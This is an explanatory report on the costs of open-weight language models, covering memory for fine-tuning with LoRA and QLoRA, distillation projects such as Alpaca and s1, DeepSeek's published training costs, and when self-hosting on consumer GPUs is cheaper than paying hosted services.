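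Open weights also let one person convert a model for everyone else. Javat and Kazakov found that converting even an 8B model to NVFP4 took more than the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090, although the card runs the converted model easily. Most users therefore download a file that Nvidia or a volunteer has already converted, and Raymond noted that volunteers had posted llama.cpp versions of K3 soon after its release. But users have to wait for someone to do this work. When Javat and Kazakov ran their tests, Nvidia's own software did not yet support GLM-4.7-Flash, a recent Chinese model, while llama.cpp supported the model but could not use NVFP4.

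## What does it cost to adapt or train a model when the weights are free?

Fine-tuning a model changes its weights, whereas running it only requires reading them. Standard fine-tuning takes far more memory than a home computer has, but since 2021, methods that need less memory have made it possible to adapt a mid-sized model on a single graphics card. Pretraining a strong model still costs millions of dollars.

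### Sixteen bytes per weight

During fine-tuning, a program gives the model an example and measures how badly it predicts each next token, a quantity called the loss. The program then computes each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the process repeats with the next examples. The standard optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to choose the size of each adjustment.

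*ZeRO* (2019), a Microsoft paper on training very large models, gives the usual count of the memory needed for training, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises it.

| Stored numbers | Bytes per weight | For a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
| More precise copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages (32-bit) | 8 | 56 GB |
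| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

The more precise copy of the weights is necessary because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number. The memory total excludes the intermediate results stored while processing each example, which take up more memory as the examples get longer.

Full fine-tuning of the same model takes 112 GB of memory, 32 times the 3.5 GB needed to run it at 4 bits. That is more than an 80 GB A100 can hold, and the Stanford team that made Alpaca split the job across eight of them. Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 45 TB, or 560 cards of that size.

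### Low-rank adaptation

Most of those 16 bytes serve to change the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional numbers. They guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to a large matrix of weights is simple enough for two much smaller matrices to describe. In low-rank adaptation, a weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

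If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is usually small. The constant α sets the strength of the change. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the two can be added. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in a 7B model, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 in total, which is 0.39% of the original. Only these need gradients and optimizer averages. They take 1 MB at 16 bytes per weight, and the fixed matrix takes 34 MB at 2 bytes per weight. Full fine-tuning of the same matrix needs 268 MB.

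On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the model's 175 billion weights at 16 bits each. The trained numbers, known as an adapter, can be stored separately from the model. With rank-4 adapters on two kinds of matrix, the file for each customised version of GPT-3 shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions sharing one copy of the model would take up about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. Alternatively, the user can permanently add the adapter, BA, to the original weights, W, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original.

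LoRA saves much less computation than memory. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications for a matrix with N rows and N columns. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² for each token: N² to produce the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to find the matrix's own gradients. LoRA avoids only the last of these and adds 6Nr for an adapter of rank r. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

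### QLoRA

With LoRA, the fixed weights take up most of the memory that training still uses, but they can be stored in fewer bits. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) kept them in 4 bits and trained a 16-bit adapter on top. The program converts each block of weights back to 16 bits for each calculation that uses it, then passes the error through the weights to the adapter.

Dettmers and colleagues designed their 4-bit format, NF4, for trained weights, which tend to follow a bell curve around zero. Its 16 values are closer together near zero, so that each represents about the same number of weights. On ordinary web text, NF4 gave an average perplexity of 27.4 over several models, compared with 34.3 for 4-bit integers. They also quantized the scales. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and rounding the scales to 8 bits reduces this to 0.127 bits, which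 saves about 3 GB for a 65B model. When a long example briefly needs more memory than the GPU has, the optimizer's state moves to the computer's main memory.

The QLoRA paper reports that full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B needs more than 780 GB of GPU memory. That is 12 bytes per weight, which matches the table above if the higher-precision copy of the weights is left out. QLoRA needed less than 48 GB. With it, the 65B model took 24 hours to fine-tune on one professional GPU, and the 33B model took less than 12 hours on a consumer GPU with 24 GB.

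*FinLoRA* (2024), a study of adapting models to financial text, found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with rank-8 adapters took 30.9 GB of GPU memory with the fixed weights stored at 16 bits and 8.3 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit run would fit on many gaming cards, whereas the 16-bit run would barely fit on an RTX 5090. Fine-tuning the 70B version at 4 bits took only 42.8 GB.

Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched 16-bit LoRA, with no loss of quality from the rounding. Across LLaMA's four sizes and two sets of training examples, models fine-tuned with NF4 averaged 53.1% on MMLU, compared with 53.0% for 16-bit LoRA. They have less evidence that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning, because they ran that comparison themselves only on models of up to 3 billion weights. They lacked the hardware to fully fine-tune much larger models.

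### When does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning, but *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several later comparisons that were less favourable. In one, covering more than 100 tasks on a small Google model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points lower than full fine-tuning. Another, from 2022, found that earlier reports of parity had used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it, which inflates the score. With separate data for the two steps and 10 to 20 repeated runs, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

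Some of these gaps came from how people set LoRA up. Hu and colleagues attached adapters only to the attention layers, and many others copied them. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B with that setup, but they could with adapters on every layer. Thinking Machines found the same on newer models, even when it gave the attention-only version a higher rank to make up for having fewer adapters. LoRA also needs larger adjustments per step than full fine-tuning, about ten times as large in Thinking Machines' experiments, so anyone who reuses the settings from full fine-tuning will underestimate how well LoRA can perform.

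The remaining limit is how much an adapter can learn, which depends on its rank. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA models with high enough rank learned as fast as fully fine-tuned ones on common instruction and reasoning datasets. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but fell behind as the number of examples grew. Continued pretraining, where a model learns from very large amounts of new text, is the hardest case. In a 2024 experiment on Llama 2 7B, LoRA with a rank of 256 matched full fine-tuning on instructions but not on continued pretraining.

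The most systematic recent comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), done for Baseten, a company that hosts and customises models. It covered nine Qwen and Llama models from 0.6B to 32B, four sets of 5,000 examples from Baseten's customers, and two batch sizes (the number of examples per adjustment), for a total of 72 comparisons. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, so the difference is consistent but usually too small to justify the extra memory. The LoRA adapters had rank 64 and contained 3.1% to 12.6% of the model's weights, far more than the 0.39% in the example above. Rank 32 was nearly as good.

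Adapters of this size take more memory on mixture-of-experts models because every expert needs its own. At rank 64, the adapters for Qwen3-Next 80B, the model that ran at 52 tokens per second on a Mac, have about 8.9 billion trainable parameters. At 16 bytes each, these would take up 142 GB, not counting the model itself. A mixture-of-experts model that runs well on a home computer may therefore need too much memory to fine-tune on the same machine, at least at that rank.

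LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weights after training and found that the two methods had changed them in structurally different ways. A test on the new task alone could miss differences in how the models behave elsewhere.

### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

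Fine-tuning also needs examples, and hiring people to write them is expensive. Distillation avoids this expense by training one model on the outputs of another. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, then used OpenAI's closed text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on the generated examples cost less than $100.

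Most of the $600 therefore went to the owner of a closed model. The figure also omits wages, and the project took nearly two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Repeating the fine-tuning cost even less. Within weeks, Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, published Alpaca-LoRA, which did it in a few hours on a single RTX 4090 gaming card, using the examples that Taori and colleagues had released.

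In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers beat text-davinci-003's by 90 wins to 89. Five students who had worked on Alpaca judged the answers to single requests, such as writing an email. Taori and colleagues warned that the test was small and that Alpaca often made up facts. For instance, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of imitation transfers ability. They fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident,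 well-organised style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors. Performance improved with a larger base model but not with more conversations.

Imitation worked much better when Gudibande and colleagues limited it to one task. A model trained on 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT on a test of the same kind. They concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take a dataset approaching the size of those used for pretraining.

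The results for Guanaco, the chatbot that Dettmers and colleagues made with QLoRA, fit this conclusion even though its training examples came from volunteers rather than ChatGPT. One day of fine-tuning on one GPU made the 65B model much more pleasant to talk to but no more knowledgeable. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 99.3% of what ChatGPT did on 80 prompts. On MMLU it scored 62.2%, slightly below the 63.4% that LLaMA 65B scored before fine-tuning.

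### s1 and the R1 distillations

By 2025 the teacher models were reasoning models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions, mostly mathematical, with step-by-step reasoning generated by a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of this training at a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices.

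DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. The table compares s1 with the 32B model from that group, using scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions.

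| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with "budget forcing" | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1 distillation, 32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview (closed) | – | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Unlike the imitations of 2023, s1 improved on hard tests with definite answers. It learned from a narrow kind of example, which Gudibande and colleagues had also found to work, but the starting model probably mattered more. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned to reason during pretraining and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. Only 53.6% of the answers in their training set were correct, which supports this explanation because the model can hardly have learned mathematics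 from them. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen in some of its experiments because Alibaba had pretrained it on material that raises its mathematics scores. s1 still scored well below o1-preview on GPQA, where factual knowledge counts for more.

Budget forcing either cuts a model's reasoning short or, when the model tries to stop, adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. Muennighoff and colleagues presented it as a way to get better answers by using more computation. The gain on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, is two problems. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, showed that scores rise with computation largely because the runs that were cut short do worse, since the model has no time to finish.

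The seven GPU-hours also cover only the last step. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 questions from 59,000 they had collected. They paid for Gemini's reasoning on all of them and had two Qwen models attempt each one to identify and discard the easy ones. The selection mattered, since training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave a score of 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, close to the 50.0% for the selected 1,000 under the same conditions.

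DeepSeek did not publish the hardware cost of its distillations. At the rate of the 394-hour run, training on 800,000 examples would take about 5,300 GPU-hours, or roughly $11,000 at $2 an hour, though example length and the number of training passes will have differed. R1's weights were free and its licence allowed distillation, so other groups could generate similar examples without a closed teacher model. Muennighoff and colleagues used R1 to generate examples for a follow-up version of s1, which scored higher than the original.

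### Reinforcement learning for nine dollars

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at problems, so it needs no worked answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the optimizer makes the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computation, but the adapter can be tiny. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable numbers to store them in.

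In April 2025, Shangshang Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California adapted DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1 in a project called Tina. They used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters on two mid-range data-centre GPUs. Their best version solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with the 28.9% that DeepSeek had reported for the starting model. They put the cost of training and testing that version at $9, and the cost of all the project's experiments at $526. The test has 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems, and picking the best of many versions somewhat overstates it.

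The $9 paid for improving a model that already reasoned well for its size. Reinforcement learning is harder without a distilled starting point. When DeepSeek trained a 32B Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning alone, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, far below the 72.6% scored by a model of the same size trained on examples from R1. The better result depended on R1, which DeepSeek had to pay to train.

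### What DeepSeek's figures include

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures for its own training costs. It made R1 by further training V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The V3 figures come from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, and the R1 figures come from its September 2025 article in Nature. Both are based on hours of use of the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

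| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without worked examples | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: generating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

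The V3 rows add up to $5.576 million, the figure that alarmed investors in January 2025, and the R1 rows to $294,000. Both figures leave out part of the cost of developing the models. DeepSeek said in its report that the V3 figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Salaries and data are missing too. The R1 figure also excludes the cost of V3 and of trials on a smaller 30B model. DeepSeek owned its GPUs, so the $2 rate is a notional rent and doesn't show how much money a company needs upfront to buy the machines. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs over its history, although those machines serve many projects.

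Even so, V3's final run was cheap for its time. Meta used 30.8 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3's final run. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. Llama's 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens therefore required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and V3's 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a ratio of 11.5. V3's mixture-of-experts design can therefore account for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch, so the savings did not come from using another developer's open weights.

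### Training small models from scratch

Hobbyists have also cut the cost of pretraining models small enough for them to afford. In 2024 Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started a contest now known as the nanoGPT speedrun, named after a teaching program by Andrej Karpathy. Entrants use eight H100s to train a model of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss on web text as quickly as possible. Karpathy's code took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was under three minutes, or about a dollar's worth of computing.

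Since the hardware is fixed, the entire fifteenfold gain comes from better methods and software. Some of these improvements have carried over to much larger models. Jordan developed an optimizer called Muon for the contest, and Moonshot AI used a modified version to pretrain its trillion-weight Kimi K2. Muon's benefit seems smaller in fine-tuning, where O'Neill and colleagues found that it lowered the loss only slightly compared with Adam.

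In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a program that carries out every stage of turning raw text into a working chatbot. The basic version takes about four hours on eight H100s and costs around $100. The resulting model has 561 million weights and scores about 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Karpathy compared talking to it with talking to a young child. In January 2026 he reported matching the performance of the largest GPT-2 for about $73. He estimated that OpenAI spent $43,000 on the original in 2019. By that estimate, faster chips and better methods cut the cost by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years.

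Both projects start from random weights, so access to someone else's saves them nothing directly. But they depend on published code and data, and open-weight models helped produce some of that data. The first version of nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Hugging Face selected the pages with a small classifier, which it had trained on ratings by Llama 3 70B. Many of the sample conversations used to fine-tune nanochat also came from open-weight models.

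### Which savings came from open weights?

s1 was fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so the cost of training that model shows roughly how much a free download saves. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32B model would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than V3. At DeepSeek's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $5.7 million. It would also take some 400,000 times the seven GPU-hours that Muennighoff and colleagues spent on fine-tuning. No fine-tuning technique saves a comparable amount. LoRA, for example, would have reduced their seven GPU-hours to about five.

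LoRA and QLoRA let people fine-tune models on smaller machines. LoRA didn't need open weights, because Hu and colleagues worked at Microsoft and could test it on GPT-3, but QLoRA did, at least at the model sizes that made it famous.

Open weights may not have made adaptation cheaper than a closed service would have, because a closed developer can also spread the cost of pretraining over many customers. In August 2023 OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.008 per thousand tokens. Alpaca's training file was 21.7 MB, according to Willison, or about 5.4 million tokens at four characters each. Three passes over it, as in the original training, would have cost about $130 at OpenAI's price, not much more than the $100 the Stanford team spent on a weaker model. But OpenAI kept the weights, so its customers could not change how the training worked. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned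 more than 1,000 models in their work on QLoRA, which required weights they could quantize themselves.

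## When is running a model yourself cheaper than paying for access?

For one person, using a hosted copy of an open-weight model is usually cheaper than running it on a home computer, because the host spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers. Owning the hardware can cost less when it is busy for much of the day and handles many requests at once.

### One user and one graphics card

The cost of a million tokens on one's own machine is

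(P ÷ h + w × e) ÷ n

where P is the price of the hardware, h the hours of use it gets before its owner replaces it, w its power draw in kilowatts, e the price of a kilowatt-hour, and n the number of tokens it generates per hour, in millions.

Suppose a graphics card costs $2,500 and lasts three years, or 26,280 hours. The computer draws 0.6 kilowatts at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and generates 100 tokens per second, which is about the maximum for an RTX 5090 running a 32B model at 4.5 bits per weight. In constant use, the card costs 9.5 cents per hour and the electricity 9 cents. An hour yields 360,000 tokens, so a million tokens cost $0.51. If the owner uses the model only 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day, the card costs $1.90 per hour of use and a million tokens cost about $5.50.

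Cards now cost much more than that. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but in late 2026 the cheapest ordinary air-cooled version at the American retailer Newegg was $6,659, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. German shops were asking at least €7,176 including tax on 30 November, after a fall of almost a fifth in two weeks, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reports. The AI industry is partly responsible, because memory manufacturers have shifted production from graphics cards to data-centre chips. With a $6,659 card, a million tokens cost $0.95 in constant use and about $14.30 at 5% use.

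In mid-2025 the cheaper hosts charged about $0.30 per million tokens written by Qwen3-32B, a model of the size assumed here, and about $0.10 per million tokens read. At those rates, a host would charge 11 cents for what the home machine produces in an hour, while the electricity alone costs 9 cents. Hosted prices would have to roughly triple before a newly bought card paid for itself, even in constant use. That could happen, since DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

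Someone who already owns the card for gaming need only count the electricity, which costs $0.25 per million tokens. At $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, a rate Knoop and Holtmann give for businesses in Germany and Italy, the electricity costs $0.67 per million tokens, more than twice the hosted price. The formula also treats the card as worthless after three years, so an owner who resells it then pays less overall than the formula implies.

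### Why batching favours the data centre

Batching means that a processor works on several requests together, so it produces a token for each request every time it reads the weights. The table applies the formula to Qwen3-8B in Nvidia's 4-bit format on a $6,659 RTX 5090, with the same electricity as before. Javat and Kazakov measured the single-user speed, and the other speeds come from Knoop and Holtmann's tests with prompts of about 256 tokens.

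| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Per request | Cost per million, constant use | Cost per million, 5% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 151 | $0.63 | $9.49 |
| 32 | 2,677 | 84 | $0.036 | $0.54 |
| 64 | 4,678 | 73 | $0.020 | $0.31 |
| 128 | 6,894 | 54 | $0.014 | $0.21 |

Running 128 requests in one batch cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 46. Each user gets about a third of the single-user speed, which is still faster than most people read. Unlike a household, a host with customers in many time zones can keep its batches full for most of the day.

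Large mixture-of-experts models increase the host's advantage. Kimi K3 uses only one in 56 of its experts for each token, so in a batch of 56 requests each expert serves one request on average, and the requests hardly share any reads of the model's weights. For each expert to serve ten requests, the batch must be about 560, and few organisations have that many requests running at once.

Batching on a home machine also stops helping once the machine runs out of memory, which each request's key-value cache takes up, or reaches its computing capacity. On the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti, gpt-oss-20b produced 488 tokens per second with either 32 or 64 requests, but the wait for the first word rose from 8 seconds to 22. Adding hardware doesn't necessarily help either. Two RTX 5090s sharing Qwen3-8B were slightly slower than one at 128 requests because the cards had to keep exchanging results.

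### Consumer cards against cheap closed models

Knoop and Holtmann calculated how long a card takes to pay for itself when it replaces a closed service:

days to break even = hardware price ÷ (daily tokens × (cloud price − own running cost))

Knoop and Holtmann assumed 30 million tokens a day, launch prices for the cards, and closed-model prices from January 2026. On these assumptions, an RTX 5090 at $2,000 takes 292 days to pay for itself against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano at $0.23 per million tokens, 59 days against GPT-5 mini at $1.13, and 4 days against Claude Opus 4.5 at $15. The Opus comparison means little, because an 8B model cannot do most of the work people buy Opus for, and Knoop and Holtmann themselves match Qwen3-8B with the cheapest closed models. Every set-up they priced breaks even in under four months against GPT-5 mini, as they claim, but only the cheapest, a single RTX 5060 Ti,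 does so against GPT-5 nano.

They also state that self-hosting is 40 to 200 times cheaper than budget cloud services, but this counts only electricity. With hardware included, they estimate that it costs $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens, which is two to twelve times cheaper than those services. If the graphics card costs $6,659, the break-even time against GPT-5 nano rises from 292 days to 974. The buyer also needs the rest of the computer. Dell was selling a complete PC with an RTX 5090 for about $7,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090*, and at that price breaking even takes three years.

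The assumed volume matters even more. Knoop and Holtmann describe 30 million tokens a day as typical of "a small team or department with moderate AI usage". If those are tokens the model writes, they equal 117,000 replies of 256 tokens each, or more than 2,300 per person in a department of 50. Software that processes documents automatically could reach that volume, but people typing questions could not. At a million tokens a day, even a $2,000 card would take 24 years to pay for itself.

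Knoop and Holtmann's calculation underestimates the savings from self-hosting when prompts are long. They divide the machine's costs by the tokens it generates, but the cloud price they use is an average of the prices for reading and writing, which suits only short prompts. When staff ask questions about company documents, a prompt might have 8,192 tokens and the answer 512, so a million tokens of answers come with 16 million tokens of prompts. GPT-5 nano would cost $1.20 for all of these tokens. The RTX 5090 generated 411 tokens per second on this kind of work with eight requests at once, which comes to $0.23 per million tokens of answers in constant use, even at the late-2026 card price. The card would pay for itself within three years if it were busy for about 3.6 hours a day. On these figures, long prompts bring the break-even point forward, whereas Knoop and Holtmann conclude that they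 delay it. The advantage of self-hosting shrinks if many prompts repeat the same text, because closed providers usually charge less for repeated text.

### A 390-fold saving on database queries

One person can also fill a batch, provided the job consists of many independent questions. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn, 2026) gives an example. BlendSQL, a program Glenn develops at the bank Capital One, lets a database query include questions for a language model, such as whether a customer's complaint concerns an engine. The model may have to answer the question separately for thousands of rows. An earlier research group spent $10,168 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for its published experiments with such queries.

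Glenn ran SemBench, a benchmark of 55 queries over text, images and audio, five times. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, existing database systems cost an average of $226.64 in total. BlendSQL with Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, cost $0.58 on an RTX 5080 with 16 GB of memory and took about a quarter of the time. It equalled or beat the alternatives on 57% of comparisons but was weaker on images and audio.

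The $0.58 is a rental price, based on Glenn's rate of $0.18 per hour for the local machine, which implies about 3.2 hours of work. That rate was at the upper end of RTX 5080 rental prices in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* reports that by late 2026 the same card cost $1,999 to buy, twice its launch price. An owner who used it 5% of the time for three years would pay about $5 for the same work, which is still more than 40 times cheaper than the Gemini runs.

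But the 390-fold figure combines savings from better software, a smaller model and cheaper hardware, and only the hardware savings require running the model locally. BlendSQL reduces the number of questions sent to the model by applying the ordinary database conditions first, asking about duplicate values only once, and stopping as soon as it has enough rows. Fewer questions would also have made Gemini cheaper, and a host could serve the same Gemma model.

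### Formal proofs on a hosted open model

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison from November 2026 in which two models were given the same 11 pages of a probability textbook to translate into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ran on a host's machines through OpenRouter and cost $4.24. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol would have cost an estimated $26.68. The researchers ran it on a subscription and worked out afterwards what OpenAI would have charged by the token.

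The open model was about 19 times cheaper per token than GPT-6.1 Sol but only six times cheaper for the job, because it read three times as many tokens. It also took 3 hours 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for GPT-6.1 Sol, and left one of the textbook's claims unproved. GPT-6.1 Sol proved a version of that claim, but only after the researchers supplied a precise statement of it. The two models followed different procedures, and neither cost includes the time people spent on preparation and checking. Fountoulakis and colleagues say that the comparison was not controlled and that models should be compared on the total cost of each accepted proof.

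Self-hosting would probably have cost more than the $4.24 charged through OpenRouter. Renting a single data-centre GPU for 3 hours 50 minutes at $2 an hour costs about $7.70, and the GPU would have sat idle whenever Lean was checking a proof. OpenRouter's price was low partly because 97% of the input tokens repeated earlier text that the provider had already processed.

Running a model yourself could be cheaper for a whole library of textbooks. One 13-hour run on a closed model cost the group about $1,300, and a month at that rate would cost around $70,000. The group is now developing a system that would run open-weight models on shared machines, where it could keep the hardware busy.

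### Why developers drop open models

None of these calculations includes the wages of the people who keep the system running. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in a live product or service, compared with 63% for closed models.

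The most common difficulties with open models were the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), and the complexity of deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. The two groups were about equally likely to mention cost and compliance, but those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems. Cost is therefore a common complaint but doesn't seem to be why developers stop using open models.

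Company size does not appear to solve the problem. Among professional developers, 54% in small businesses and 73% in large enterprises ran closed models in production, while the shares for open models were 53% and 57%. SlashData infers that companies can't fix the problem with more money or staff, and blames immature tools. Large companies may also prefer closed services with security certifications and a support contract. The 12-point gap is also a poor measure of failed projects, because a developer who experiments with an open model and then launches a product on a closed one adds to the gap even if no project failed. SlashData's summary doesn't separate developers who host their own models from those who pay a host, so it can't show how much of the trouble comes from running the hardware.

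### What privacy and control cost

Self-hosting is most likely to save money on automated work that arrives in large batches, doesn't need immediate results, and can be done by a small model. Compared with a service at GPT-5 nano's price, a $6,659 card has to process about 27 million tokens of short requests a day for three years to pay for itself. Many companies that cut their bills do so by choosing a smaller model, which they can run themselves or access through a host. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes software for building apps, comparing the use of frontier models for routine tasks to "chartering a jet to cross the street".

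For lighter use, running a model yourself costs more, but the extra money buys privacy and control. Someone who buys a $6,659 card and runs a 32B model 5% of the time would spend about $6,780 over three years, including electricity, to generate 473 million tokens. The same output would have cost $142 at the mid-2025 hosted price. The difference of about $185 a month may be easy to justify for a law firm or hospital that can't send its files to anyone else, or for a company that needs a model to stay exactly the same for years. Someone who already owned the card would spend only about $118 on electricity, which is less than the hosted price.

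Renting a GPU by the hour avoids paying for idle hardware and still lets the customer choose and modify the model, but the data is on someone else's machine. Knoop and Holtmann rented theirs through a marketplace where individuals rent out their computers, which is fine for benchmarks but not for patient records. A machine in the customer's own office also has to be secured to keep data private.

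## How much of the fall in AI prices is due to open weights?

Since 2023, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen several-fold a year on most measures. Open weights probably account for less than half of that fall. Open-weight models sell for far less than closed ones, but much of the decline comes from better chips and more efficient models, and closed developers have set some of the lowest prices.

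### How far have prices fallen?

Researchers usually measure the fall in AI prices by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research group Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other levels of performance, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch was unsure whether they would persist.

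Guido Appenzeller's *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), written for the investment firm a16z, estimates that the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU fell a thousandfold in three years, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens. The $0.06 model was a small open-weight Llama hosted by a third party. Stanford's AI Index used a harder target, GPT-3.5's MMLU score, and found a price of $0.07. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, that was the price of Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, a closed Google model. By late 2024, both an open and a closed model were selling for a few cents per million tokens.

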